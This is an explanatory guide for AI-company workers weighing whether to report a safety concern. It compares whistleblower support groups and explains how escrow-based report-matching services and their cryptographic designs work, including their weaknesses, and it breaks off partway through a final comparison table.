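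Workers who decide to go public may want help with the press too. AIWI's profile *Whistleblower Aid* describes how the group of that name helped Frances Haugen release documents from Facebook. The group arranged congressional hearings and coordinated coverage with The Wall Street Journal and the television programme 60 Minutes. When Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, accused the company of reckless security practices, Whistleblower Aid and an outside law firm submitted his disclosures to three federal agencies and several congressional committees.

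Someone who does not want to contact anyone yet can read the free legal, media and security guides in *The Tech Worker Handbook*. Ozoma points out in *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook* that technology companies have whole departments for these subjects and can hire almost unlimited outside help. A guide cannot tell Nora how the law applies to her contract, but she can read one on her own device without telling anyone about her concern.

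### Comparing five organisations

Psst and The Signals Network offer the widest range of help. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the commercial litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, focuses on legal costs in AI safety cases. Whistleblower Aid represents people in sensitive jobs, and about half of its cases are in technology, according to AIWI. The Government Accountability Project, the oldest of the five, has more than 40 years of experience and has helped over 8,000 whistleblowers, by AIWI's count.

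| Organisation | Who can ask | Where | Cost to the worker | Do lawyers handle intake? | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psst | Current and former technology workers | Global, or the US and UK; AIWI's pages differ | Free | Yes | Legal, living, security and mental health costs |
| The Signals Network | People with public-interest information from their work, in technology and other fields | US and international | Free | Yes | Similar, but not long-term living costs |
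| Whistleblower Aid | People in sensitive jobs, mainly in technology and government | US, with partner lawyers abroad | Free, apart from a small share of any SEC award | Its own team does, but gives legal advice only after checking identity | None |
| LASST | Employees, contractors and other AI insiders, plus their supporters | Legal issues in the US | Free | Its lawyers can advise applicants directly | Legal costs only |
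| Government Accountability Project | Workers who have reported wrongdoing or are considering it | Mainly the US | First inquiry free, then about $85 to $175 an hour for those who can pay | Yes | None listed |

Nora's concern fits Psst and LASST most easily. Whistleblower Aid might turn her down because she cannot say which law her company has broken. It takes cases where it is unclear whether a law was broken, but only if someone suspects that one was. A lawyer elsewhere might first help her work out whether the omitted test could have misled investors. If it could have, she would have a stronger reason to apply.

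LASST's fund may not be available, however. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last updated in April 2026, marks it as inactive, while AIWI still listed it in July. If the fund is open, whistleblowers do not have to prove financial need, according to AIWI's *LASST*. It can pay for legal advice before a disclosure, technical consultants who assist the lawyers, and a worker's defence against retaliation. But LASST prefers to pay after a client has incurred the costs, so the worker might have to find the money first. The Signals Network prefers to fund upcoming expenses and processes applications in a day or two, according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*.

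The Government Accountability Project charges far less than most private lawyers, but a 100-hour case would still cost a client between $8,500 and $17,500, before travel and other expenses. Its *Online Intake Application* says that ability to pay is not the main factor in deciding whom to represent.

The organisations also want different amounts of information at the start. LASST asks for a very general description, with nothing that might breach a duty of confidentiality to an employer. Psst asks for details of the concern but no documents. Whistleblower Aid wants a summary of the wrongdoing with dates, along with the worker's position and how she learned about it. She can leave her name out of the first message, but Whistleblower Aid's *SecureDrop* explains that she must prove her identity before its lawyers can advise her. The Government Accountability Project asks for a name, an address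 and an employment history on its form, and may not review an incomplete one.

A worker might begin with a group that lets them talk to a lawyer before giving their name. AIWI lists Psst, The Signals Network and LASST as offering anonymous first consultations. Unless the matter is urgent, it recommends approaching one organisation at a time so that fewer people know about the case.

Response times also vary. In July 2025 Psst aimed to answer requests for advice within three business days. Whistleblower Aid generally tells people within two weeks if it is turning them down, and deletes their messages 30 days later. The Government Accountability Project may take a month to review an application, and it warns applicants that they remain responsible for any legal deadlines in the meantime. A worker who has just lost her job could miss the deadline to bring a claim while she waits for a reply.

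No organisation promises to accept everyone. The Signals Network's *TSN 2024 Overview Infographic Updated* (2025) reports 151 requests for support in 2024 and 40 whistleblowers supported. These figures don't give an acceptance rate, because some of the 40 may have first asked for help in an earlier year and some requests may have had nothing to do with whistleblowing. Even so, the gap between the two figures is large enough that a worker should probably have a second organisation in mind.

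### Contractors and workers overseas

Many of the people who label data for AI systems or check the systems' answers work for outsourcing companies, often far from the US and Europe. If Nora's company had hired a firm in Nairobi to grade its chatbot's medical advice, a grader there might have seen the same dangerous answers as Nora without knowing that a safety report existed.

The grader could use Third Opinion, which accepts people who work on frontier AI "in some way, shape, or form" and does not exclude any country. The grader might usefully ask how often a chatbot must fail on medical advice before its developer should delay a release. But outsourced workers may not know which model they are grading or who will use it, so they could find the answer harder to apply than Nora would.

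Legal help is harder to find. LASST accepts contractors but covers only legal issues in the US. The Signals Network is a better match because it works internationally and does not require a particular type of employment. AIWI's page on Psst's grants describes them as global, but AIWI's directory lists Psst under the US and UK, so a worker in Kenya would need to ask whether they qualify. The Government Accountability Project's form has space for an employer outside the US and includes a question about work for contractors of publicly traded companies, but its lawyers may not be able to act under another country's law.

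Some national organisations can fill part of this gap. Protect advises on about 3,000 cases a year in the UK, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk gives free legal advice in Germany. AIWI's directory lists no organisation dedicated to Africa, Asia or Latin America, so a worker there may need an international group to find and pay for a local lawyer.

Overseas contract workers do sometimes get this support. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Kenya for the outsourcing company Sama, later spoke publicly about the working conditions. AIWI names him among the whistleblowers whom organisations in its funding guide have supported. TIME has since reported that Sama, a former contractor for Meta and OpenAI, was liquidating and citing lawsuits, according to the episode notes for *When The Chips Are Down*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech. When an outsourcing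 company closes, its former workers may struggle to recover money from it, and the AI company that used their work may argue that it never employed them.

The security advice can also be difficult to follow. The support organisations tell workers to stay off their employer's devices and networks, and AIWI recommends using a private computer and a public network. One data worker told BehanBox, a news site, that they had no laptop or Wi-Fi at home while working for CloudFactory, a data-labelling company. To earn more, the worker pretended to leave the office each evening, hid in the washroom and did tasks for another platform, Remotasks. CloudFactory found out and fired the worker, officially for breaching the contract by doing similar work elsewhere.

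A worker may need only a phone to contact some services. Psst lets people use its site from a personal phone, and The Signals Network accepts messages through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. But a worker who can get online only at the office has no safe way to use either.

After being fired, the worker who spoke to BehanBox kept helping to set up the Data Labellers Association and interviewed other data workers for a research project. An association like this could help people who work alone on small tasks find out whether others have seen the same problem, though it cannot replace a lawyer.

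## How does a service match workers who have similar concerns?

Members of a workers' association can ask one another what they have seen. Nora cannot easily do that at her own company, because one of the other four testers might mention her question to a manager. She can instead leave a report with a matching service. If a colleague reports a similar problem to the service, it notifies both of them that someone else is worried too.

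### How escrow changes the choice

These services are a form of information escrow, in which a third party holds a report and passes it on only when an agreed condition is met. Dating services used the idea early on. In 2004, one at Yale let graduating students secretly list the people they liked and paired those who had named each other, producing 856 couples.

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed a similar system for reporting sexual harassment at universities. A student would deposit a complaint about a professor, and the service would send it to the university only if another student complained about the same person. They wanted to solve the first-mover problem. They thought an escrow could also help whistleblowers, such as officers in the Los Angeles Police Department, which used to transfer officers to posts far from their homes if they reported misconduct.

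An escrow could change Nora's choice. Suppose she values reporting the missing test alongside a colleague at +4, reporting it alone at −10 and staying silent at 0. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague will back her up, the expected result of reporting openly is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.8, so she stays silent. She would report openly only if she were more than 71% sure of support. If she puts the report in escrow, the service releases it only if a colleague deposits one too. She no longer risks the loss of 10, and her expected result is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

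Making a deposit still takes time and carries some risk of a leak. If Nora rated those drawbacks at 1, she would deposit only if she thought the chance of a match was above 25%. This makes an escrow hard to start, because people may ignore a service they think nobody else uses. Ayres and Unkovic therefore suggested launching at a few universities first, where most potential users could hear about it.

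An escrow can also reduce the number of complaints that reach anyone, because some people who would have complained openly may instead deposit a report that is never matched. Ayres and Unkovic simulated this with inputs they got by informally asking professors and students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow. If the university offered one, 5% of those people would use it instead, as would 15% of the people who would otherwise stay silent. Under these assumptions, the escrow raised the chance that a harasser would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. But when they assumed that 70% of victims would complain openly, the escrow reduced that chance from 94.6% to 93.8%. The inputs are guesses, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which is that an escrow helps most where nearly everyone would otherwise keep quiet.

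### From Callisto to Psst

Callisto, a US nonprofit founded by Jess Ladd, put a similar idea into practice. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* describes its first version, which colleges offered to their students. A student could send a report to the college immediately or hold it until another student named the same perpetrator, at which point the college would receive both reports. Eight universities had adopted the system by 2017. Callisto says that survivors who used it were six times more likely to report an assault, although people who seek out a reporting tool may already be more willing to report.

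In 2019 Callisto ended its formal partnerships with colleges and began offering its services directly to survivors. The current version, Callisto Vault, dates from 2022. A survivor enters the state where the incident happened, her contact details and something that uniquely identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number, email address or social media handle. According to Callisto, if two people enter the same identifier, a legal options counsellor checks the match and contacts each of them separately. The college and the police learn nothing unless a survivor decides to tell them. Callisto reports that 15% of the entries in a two-year pilot had a match.

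Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that Psst loosely modelled its Safe on Callisto Vault. Jones reports that Psst built the first prototype with Hush Line, an open-source tip line. Like Callisto, Psst involves a legal adviser after a match and before any further step. But it has to match reports differently, because a problem with an AI product has no identifier, such as a phone number, to match on. Two workers may describe the same problem in different words, or each may have seen a different part of it.

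### A report in the Safe

Nora opens the Safe on her own phone, away from her employer's network, and writes a description of the missing test. She then has three options, which Psst describes as follows:

- **Wait for a match.** Psst keeps the report encrypted unless another one matches it, and then offers her a conversation with a lawyer.
- **Get advice now.** Psst's lawyers receive the report immediately, whether or not it matches anything.
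- **Store it privately.** The Safe keeps a dated record that she can use later if she decides to act.

To choose either of the first two options, Nora must confirm that she wants legal advice. Psst says this confirmation brings her report under legal privilege. She must also leave contact details so that Psst can reach her, but she can use an encrypted email address that does not contain her name.

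Nora chooses to wait for a match. She can tag her report with the name of her company, her department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers need to be able to read these tags because they use them to look for similar reports. Software in her browser encrypts the rest of the report before sending it to Psst.

| Part of the report | Encrypted? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the problem | Yes | Psst's legal team, using its key |
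| Contact details | Yes | Psst's legal team, using its key |
| Tags for company, department and type of concern | No | Psst's legal team, without a key |

Psst says that only the legal team has the key. The lawyers could therefore open a report before it has a match, although Psst promises they won't. Psst does not say whether privately stored reports use a different key. It does say that an intruder in the database would see only "garbled code". That should be true of the encrypted text, but an intruder might be able to read the tags if Psst keeps them in the same database.

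When the tags on two reports look similar, a lawyer decrypts both to check whether they match. If they do, the lawyer contacts each worker separately to discuss legal options. Psst promises that neither worker will see the other's identity or report at this stage. Each worker can then stop, continue alone or agree to work with the other. If both agree, Psst can help them approach a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist.

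Ayres and Unkovic preferred a stricter system, in which the service automatically forwards matched complaints to the authorities. They also leaned towards banning withdrawals for a year or two. Under those rules, each person would know that the other could not back out. Psst gives Nora more control, but she cannot be sure that a match will lead to a joint report. The first-mover problem could return after the match if each worker waits for the other to commit. A lawyer could avoid this by privately asking each of them whether she would go ahead if the other did.

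When Jones wrote about the service in August 2025, Psst's lawyers were still matching reports by hand, and Psst was developing an algorithm with a university technology lab to take over the task. Psst says the next version of the Safe will match reports automatically but gives no date. Until Psst announces the change, depositors should assume that a lawyer will read their tags and may open their reports to check a possible match.

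### The chance of a match

Nora's chance of a match depends on how many colleagues know about the problem and how likely each of them is to deposit a report. Suppose n workers know, including Nora, and each deposits independently with probability p. The chance that none of her n − 1 colleagues does so is (1 − p)^(n − 1). Once Nora has deposited her own report, her chance of at least one match is therefore:

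1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

If 20 workers know, including Nora, and each of the other 19 has a 5% chance of depositing a report, her chance of a match is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. If only the five testers know, it is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The table also shows the chances if the service waits for three reports instead of two.

| Workers who know | Chance that each deposits | Nora's chance if two reports are enough | Nora's chance if three are needed |
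|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 20% | 59% | 18% |
| 20 | 5% | 62% | 25% |
| 20 | 20% | 99% | 92% |

These figures apply to a worker who has already deposited a report. The chance that a problem produces any match is much lower, because at least two people have to come forward. If each worker has a 5% chance of depositing a report, the chance of a match is about 26% for a group of 20 and 2% for a group of five. A service could therefore reassure many of its depositors and still miss most of the problems that workers know about.

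Private deposits presumably do not count towards a match, since Psst says it does not share them with anyone. Gibson told GIJN that most people so far had wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately, which leaves fewer reports waiting in the Safe. She also said the system had found at least one match.

The formula assumes that workers decide independently, but the same event may influence all of them. The October dismissals at OpenAI, for example, could have made many of its staff more afraid to report at the same time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company frightens all 20 workers into silence, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance of depositing a report. Each worker's chance still averages 5%. But if Nora would deposit a report in either case, her chance of a match falls from 62% to 43%.

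Shared influences can also help. If Nora deposits a report because a colleague gave the whole team a talk about the Safe, her teammates are more likely to deposit one too. Her deposit is therefore evidence that a match is more likely than one would estimate from the average. Workers may also respond to one another directly. A tester who hears that somebody else has used the Safe may not bother to deposit a report, even though hers would complete the match.

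Raising the threshold from two to three would let each worker come forward with more people, but many more reports would go unmatched. In Ayres and Unkovic's simulation, the share of deposits that never found a match rose from nearly 75% to 97.1%. A higher threshold might attract more cautious people, but to make up for the lost matches, the share of otherwise silent victims who used the escrow would have had to rise from 15% to almost 36%. Ayres and Unkovic concluded that two was probably the best threshold.

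Ayres and Unkovic also considered letting each person choose a threshold. Suppose five people ask for groups of at least 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. The service releases nothing after the first four reports, because no group among them is large enough for all its members. The fifth report completes a group of four, which the service releases, while the person who asked for 99 keeps waiting. Ayres and Unkovic worried that this would be hard to explain to users, who might not understand why their report was still waiting when the number of reports had reached their threshold.

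### Missed and false matches

If Nora is the only person who knows about the missing test, she gains nothing by waiting for a matching report. In Ayres and Unkovic's simulation, an escrow reduced the chance that someone who had harassed only one person would be investigated from 10% to 9.5%, because a few victims waited for a match that could never come. When a company divides information among its staff, more problems are known to only one person.

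A match can also involve workers who saw different parts of the same problem. Nora knows about the test, somebody in communications may know who removed it from the safety report, and somebody in customer support may have read complaints about the chatbot's advice. A lawyer who read all three workers' reports could see how they fit together. But if the workers tag them "safety testing", "communications" and "customer support", the lawyer might not think to compare them.

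Matching on the company's name alone would catch these links but create more false matches. If ten people at Nora's company used the Safe, there would be 45 possible pairs, and the lawyers would have to open all ten reports to compare them. Most pairs might have nothing in common. Every unnecessary check also means a lawyer reads a report that its author wanted sealed until there was a match.

Similar reports may differ greatly in seriousness. Ayres and Unkovic compare a professor who demands sex and threatens a student's grades with one who makes inappropriate jokes in lectures. If a service matched complaints about the two, the student with the more serious complaint could be almost as exposed as if she had complained alone. Nora would have a similar problem if her only match was a colleague who thought the chatbot sounded cold when people told it they were ill. Psst's lawyers can judge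 how close a match is before anything leaves the Safe. But they cannot show Nora the other report without its author's permission, so she has to rely on their judgement.

An employer could also try to trigger a match deliberately. Suppose a manager suspects that somebody has reported the missing test. The manager deposits a fake report about it and chooses to hear from Psst only if there is a match. If a lawyer calls, the manager learns that another report exists, even if the lawyer reveals nothing about Nora. If only five people knew about the test, that knowledge could put her in danger.

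Ayres and Unkovic call this kind of deposit a fishing expedition. They hoped to discourage it by checking that depositors belonged to the university, banning early withdrawals and subjecting people who made false complaints to scrutiny. Callisto asks new users to verify a university email address and accepts reports only from people who experienced the harassment or assault. Psst lets people deposit reports anonymously and decline to go further after a match, which protects honest workers but makes fishing easier. Its lawyers read both reports before they call anyone. They may notice a fake that lacks detail, but a manager who knew they looked for this could write a more convincing one.

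Two honest reports can also come from the same rumour. Suppose Nora tells a colleague about the test over lunch and both of them use the Safe that evening. Psst would have two reports but only one witness. In the separate calls, a lawyer could ask each of them what she saw herself and what she heard from others. Their answers would affect how strong the matching reports are as evidence. If each report were independently four times as likely to appear when the company had hidden the test as when it had not, the two together would be 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely. If the second report only repeated the first, the figure would stay at about four.

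### How much do two matching reports prove?

Ayres and Unkovic expected escrow to make matching reports more convincing. After a public accusation, others can copy its details, deliberately or because the news has changed how they remember their own experience. People who deposit sealed reports do not know what anyone else has written. If two of them independently describe the same unusual behaviour, it is harder to believe that they made it up.

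*Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) presents an economic model in which there is no hard evidence, and the accused person is either guilty and may have victims, or innocent and may face false accusers. Reporting is equally burdensome for victims and false accusers, and both gain the same benefit if the authorities act. They differ mainly in that a real victim has more reason to expect that another accuser exists, because guilty people tend to repeat their offences.

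This difference affects who speaks first in public. The first accuser takes a risk, but her report may encourage somebody else to speak. A real victim is more confident that this will happen, so she is more likely to go first, while a false accuser is more likely to wait and join in later. An early public accusation is therefore some evidence that the accuser is telling the truth.

In the model, an escrow makes it impossible to tell victims from false accusers by who was willing to report first. Depositing a sealed report has almost no downside, so both groups do so immediately. Lee says in the American Economic Association's *Breaking the silence* (2020) that an escrow removes the temptation to wait but also the incentive to encourage others: "Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect."

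One of Lee and Suen's numerical examples shows how large the effect could be. A real victim has a 30% chance that another victim exists, while a false accuser has a 10% chance that another false accuser exists. When accusations are public, 22% of victims speak up immediately, compared with 8% of false accusers. Guilty and innocent people are otherwise equally likely to attract accusers. Lee and Suen's formulas then give these results:

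- Two public accusations, with the first made promptly, are (0.30 × 0.22) ÷ (0.10 × 0.08), or about eight times, as likely against a guilty person as against an innocent one.
- Two matching reports in escrow are 0.30 ÷ 0.10, or three times, as likely.

If the authorities wanted a ratio of at least five before they acted, two reports in escrow would not be enough. People would expect this and stop depositing reports. Some of them would have spoken up publicly if that had been allowed, so the escrow would have made matters worse.

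That result depends on every accusation having to go through the escrow, which is not the case for Psst's users. Nora can still report the missing test openly. Lee and Suen also studied accusations without hard evidence, whereas Nora's company should have a record of her test, and a regulator with the right powers could ask to see it. A matched report that identifies the test could therefore be useful to the regulator even if the match itself proves little.

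Under these formulas, a match should count for more when many people must have seen the problem. In the example above, the ratio is only three because even real victims often have no fellow victim. If five testers worked on the same test, each could reasonably expect the others to have noticed the result, while someone who invented a problem would probably have no one to back them up. If the chance of a match were 80% for a real problem and 10% for an invented one, the ratio would be eight. A match is also more likely when many people have seen the problem, which makes such problems the best case for this kind of service.

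### When waiting is risky

Nora's concern is too urgent to leave in the Safe for months, so she could choose immediate legal advice instead. Psst aims to arrange a conversation within five days and provides a Signal contact for more urgent cases. Nora would lose the reassurance of a match, but a lawyer could help her decide whether to act without one.

Waiting can also cost a worker money. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue over fraud against the government and receive up to 30% of the money recovered, but only the first person to bring the claim qualifies. A worker who left evidence of such fraud in escrow could lose the award to a colleague who sued first. Ayres and Unkovic note that some workers may still prefer to wait because they fear their evidence is too weak to win alone.

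A report waiting for a match also depends on the service staying open. In September 2024 Callisto announced that it would probably have to close unless it raised $1 million. It stopped accepting new accounts and warned that it would have to delete its users' data if it shut down and could not find another organisation to take over the technology. Users would have had time to download their records, but unmatched entries could no longer have been matched. Callisto later raised enough to continue and restored the service.

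Ayres and Unkovic wanted depositors to be able to turn a waiting report into an ordinary complaint at any time. They also suggested that the service warn people when a legal deadline approached. Psst doesn't mention such a reminder in its instructions for the Safe, so Nora should ask a lawyer about deadlines before she decides to wait.

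## Can reports be matched without trusting the people who run the service?

Nora's report in the Safe stays sealed only because Psst's lawyers, who have the key, keep their promise not to open it early. Nora may trust them, but another worker might worry that an intruder will steal the key or that a powerful company will pressure the lawyers.

Cryptographers have designed several systems in which no single person can open an unmatched report. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked on one with Psst for four months in 2025. Trapp, a senior engineer at the lab, says the team took on two problems. The first was how a worker can prove that she belongs to an organisation without revealing her name, which the "Right to Warn" letter asked for without explaining how to do it. The second was how to keep her report unreadable until another one matches it, so that nobody takes a risk by going first.

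### The Rendezvous Protocol

The lab's method for keeping reports sealed is called the Rendezvous Protocol. Suppose Nora and a colleague both report the missing test, and Psst has decided that two reports are enough for a match. By Trapp's account, the protocol would then work like this:

1. Nora's device encrypts her report with a one-time key derived from Psst's public key. Anyone can use a public key to lock a message, but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it.
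2. The software splits the encrypted report into fragments.
3. It sends the fragments to several servers, each run by a different organisation.
4. Nora includes a proof of employment and a tag, such as her company's name and "AI safety".
5. When her colleague submits a report with the same tag, each server separately sends Psst its fragments of both reports.
6. Once enough servers have done this, Psst's own device reassembles the reports and decrypts them with the private key. The number of servers needed is called a quorum.

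Psst therefore has the private key but not the encrypted reports, which are stored as fragments across the servers. An intruder who broke into a quorum of the servers would get only encrypted text, because the servers don't have the key. Psst's lawyers could not open Nora's report early without fragments from a quorum of the servers.

This improves on the present Safe, but reports could still be opened early. If Psst chose all the server operators and they did whatever it asked, Nora would still have to trust Psst, as she does now.

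If one server withholds its fragment, sends a forged one or releases a real one too soon, the remaining servers can still protect the report and deliver it when a match arrives. Trapp adds that the recipient can identify and ban a server that misbehaves.

### How to split a secret

The protocol relies on a form of threshold cryptography, which splits a secret among several parties so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to recover it. Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979.

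Suppose Nora wants to share the number 7 among three servers so that any two can recover it. She uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. She picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and writes the equation of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Each server gets the value at a different point:

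| Server | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 | 5 |

Servers 1 and 2 can recover the secret by finding the slope of the line. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the value goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair of servers would get the same answer.

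Server 1 cannot do this alone. Its share shows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and Nora chose the slope at random, so one share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power the server has.

To require three servers instead of two, Nora could add a random multiple of x² to the equation, because it takes three points to determine a curve of that kind. Real systems use much larger numbers. Callisto, for example, used a 78-digit prime in place of 11.

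A larger quorum makes a report harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of taking control of each of three servers. If any two servers can reassemble a report, the attacker has a 2.8% chance of controlling enough of them, compared with 10% for a single server. Requiring all three would reduce this to 0.1%. But if each server also had an independent 10% chance of shutting down, the chance of losing the report would be 27% when all three were needed and 2.8% when two were enough.

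These figures depend on the servers being independent. If the same cloud company hosted all three, one break-in or court order might expose them all, and splitting the report would add very little protection.

### What counts as a match?

In the Rendezvous Protocol, a lawyer cannot judge whether two reports match, because nobody can read either report until after the match. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* defines matching reports as those about the same company and the same type of issue, such as "fraud" or "AI safety".

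That is a loose definition for a large AI company. If a colleague in another building reported that the company had weakened its protections against cyberattacks, that report would have the same tag as Nora's. The servers would release both, even though neither report corroborates the other. More specific tags would reduce this risk but could miss genuine matches, as in the present Safe. The protocol prevents a curious lawyer from reading Nora's report, but makes it more likely that a lawyer will read it because of a false match.

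Tags could also reveal to the people who run the servers that somebody at Nora's company had reported a safety concern. Trapp says that outsiders cannot tell whether one person or many have raised an issue. But the servers must recognise identical tags to count them, and Trapp does not say whether their operators could also read the tags.

Scrambling the tags might not help much on its own. With 20 companies and 10 types of issue, there are only 200 possible tags. If anyone could scramble a tag, an operator could scramble all 200 and match the results to those on the server. Callisto's designers faced a similar problem with phone numbers, and their solution appears below.

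### How can a worker prove where she works?

A matching service needs some way to keep out strangers. Otherwise, someone with no connection to Nora's company could submit a report with the same tag and cause hers to open. But the obvious checks could expose her. If Psst sent a confirmation link to her work email, for example, her employer might see it.

The lab built prototypes of three alternatives. Each uses evidence that already exists for another purpose, so the employer does not have to issue a special credential.

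The network proof uses the blocks of internet addresses that large organisations own. Someone who connects from one of these addresses is probably inside the organisation's network. The lab's software disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website, because the employer may be able to see which sites its staff open. The checking server then issues a signed token certifying that an anonymous user was recently on that company's network. The worker can present the token later from somewhere else.

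The web proof uses a site such as LinkedIn or GitHub that has already verified a worker's company email address. A browser extension built on TLSNotary, an open-source tool, makes a cryptographic record of what the site sent to her browser. She can hide her name and most of the email address and still prove that the site listed a verified address at the company.

Mail servers sign outgoing messages to combat spam, and the email proof uses these signatures. A signature shows that a message came through the company's mail server, but not who has the message now, so a journalist who received an email from Nora could use it to pose as an employee. To prevent this, the lab's tool generates an innocuous message for the worker to send from her work account to her personal one. The prototype uses a random grocery list. If the signed message contains the right groceries, the sender must have been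 taking part in the check.

| Proof | What it establishes | Who may be unable to use it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Someone was recently on the company's network | Former staff, remote workers and people at small companies without their own address blocks | Visitors and others who are not employees may use the network |
| Notarised web session | A website verified the account holder's company email address | Anyone who never verified a work address on a suitable site | The person may have left the company, or may be using somebody else's account |
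| Signed email | Someone could send a chosen message from a company address | Former staff and workers with no company email | An intruder or colleague may be using the account |

The web proof is the only one that works well for former employees, provided they verified their address before they left. It is therefore weaker evidence that someone still works at the company. None of the proofs shows a person's job, so they could not distinguish a safety tester from a salesperson.

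Contractors may have trouble with all three. The worker in Nairobi who grades the chatbot's medical advice might be able to prove a connection to an outsourcing company, but the service would also need to know that the company works for Nora's employer.

The network proof also conflicts with Psst's current safety advice. Psst tells people who open the Safe on a work device or network to leave, because their employer may already have logged the visit. The lab's disguise is meant to solve that problem, but a worker would be relying on it where her employer can watch her most closely.

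For the email proof, a worker uploads an email, which normally contains the sender's full address, to a server that checks it. Trapp says the resulting credential proves only that the worker has an address at the company. Whoever runs the server might still be able to see whose address it is, unless the software hides it before the upload. A worker would want to know whether it does before using the tool.

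Trapp acknowledges that some non-employees could pass the network check. Psst's research with whistleblowers suggested little risk of outsiders posing as staff at large technology companies, and lawyers or journalists could filter out fake reports later. Filtering later is reasonable for deciding which tips deserve attention. But if a fake report triggers a match, a lawyer will have read Nora's genuine report before anyone spots the fake.

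Proof of employment does not keep out a hostile employer. If a manager suspects Nora, that manager also works for the company and can pass every check. The same manager could also create new company email accounts and pose as several people. Even an honest worker might obtain two proofs and submit two reports. This is hard to stop without linking each proof to a particular person, which the proofs are designed to avoid.

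### Callisto's approach

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier way to keep reports sealed. It uses secret sharing to split the key that unlocks matching reports, and gives each report one share.

Suppose two survivors of sexual assault enter the phone number of the same man. The system turns that number into the same line for both, say y = 7 + 3x, where 7 is the key. It then uses each survivor's account to choose a point on the line. One report contains the point (1, 10) and the other contains (2, 13). A lawyer needs both points to calculate the key and open the reports.

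If a survivor enters the same man's number twice, the system chooses the same point each time, so she cannot accidentally create a match with herself. The database can still match reports from different survivors because reports about the same person have the same scrambled label, which does not reveal who that person is.

The weakness is that a computer could try every ten-digit phone number, since there are at most ten billion. Callisto's designers therefore made the conversion depend on another secret key, which they divided between two servers with different administrators. A survivor's browser gets the converted number from these servers without revealing the original to them. The servers also limit how often anyone can request a conversion, which slows guessing.

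Those limits would no longer apply to someone who stole both parts of the server key, and the thief could find out whom the reports accused. A correct guess would also produce the whole line, so in principle a lawyer who had access to an encrypted report and guessed the right phone number could open it without waiting for a match.

Guessing would be an even bigger problem for an AI reporting service that used this method, because there are so few AI companies. The service could add more detail to the tag, but the two workers would then have to choose exactly the same details for their reports to match.

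### Attacks on Callisto and two rival designs

In *Cryptography for #MeToo*, Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019) found three weaknesses in Callisto's design. A malicious user could alter the identity attached to an accusation and file extra ones, which might force a genuine report open or frame another user. Someone with an account could also work with the database operator to count the reports about a particular person. Finally, the key servers' operators could see when each user submitted a report, because users had to log in to those servers first.

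Even the time of a login can hint at what a report is about. If Nora logged in an hour after her company published its safety report, someone who saw the login might guess what she wrote about.

Kuykendall and colleagues proposed WhoToo, a system that divides authority among several servers. Users register under their real names and get a key that lets them sign accusations anonymously. The servers can check that a registered user signed an accusation, but they cannot tell which user unless enough of them cooperate, which they do only when the number of accusations against one person reaches a set level.

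WhoToo keeps its count in an encrypted polynomial. To see how this works without the encryption, suppose that the servers have received two reports about company 5 and one about company 8. They would store:

F(x) = (x − 5)²(x − 8)

Company 5 appears twice, so the curve's slope is zero at x = 5. The servers test whether a company has at least two reports by checking whether the slope is zero at its number. But the slope here is (x − 5)(3x − 21), which is also zero at 7, although nobody has reported company 7. WhoToo avoids such false alarms by multiplying the polynomial by a random one before each test. The calculation uses enormous numbers, so the chance of a mistake is then negligible.

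Attackers who control no more servers than the system can tolerate can learn nothing about unmatched accusations except their total number. But each new accusation has to be compared with every earlier one, so the system slows down as accusations accumulate. Kuykendall and colleagues expected it to be fast enough in practice but had not measured its speed.

In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), Arun, Kate and colleagues took a similar approach but let each person choose how many matching reports they wanted. They argued that one or two supporters might not protect someone who accuses an employer, and suggested that a threshold of 50 or more could be appropriate. A threshold that high might work for a company-wide fraud, but it would be useless to Nora if only five people knew about her test.

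Letting people choose how many supporters their report needs before it is released creates an opportunity for a spy. A manager could file a fake report that matches Nora's and ask for 5,000 supporters. The fake would almost certainly never be released, so the manager would risk almost nothing. If the manager had also corrupted one server, they might learn from it whether the fake matched another report.

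Arun and colleagues prevent this by sorting reports by how many more matches they need. The servers can compare two reports only if both need the same number. A manager who wants to find Nora's report must therefore file one that is just as likely to be released as hers, and its release would also reveal the manager's name. The honest servers also file meaningless reports at random times so that an observer cannot tell when a real one arrives.

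In this design, each new report takes the same amount of computation, however many are already waiting. Arun and colleagues built a prototype and found it fast enough for typical use. The tradeoff is that the servers can sometimes detect which reports match before releasing them.

| Design | What server operators can learn before a match | Who could learn more by working together | Defence against guesses and fakes |
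|---|---|---|---|
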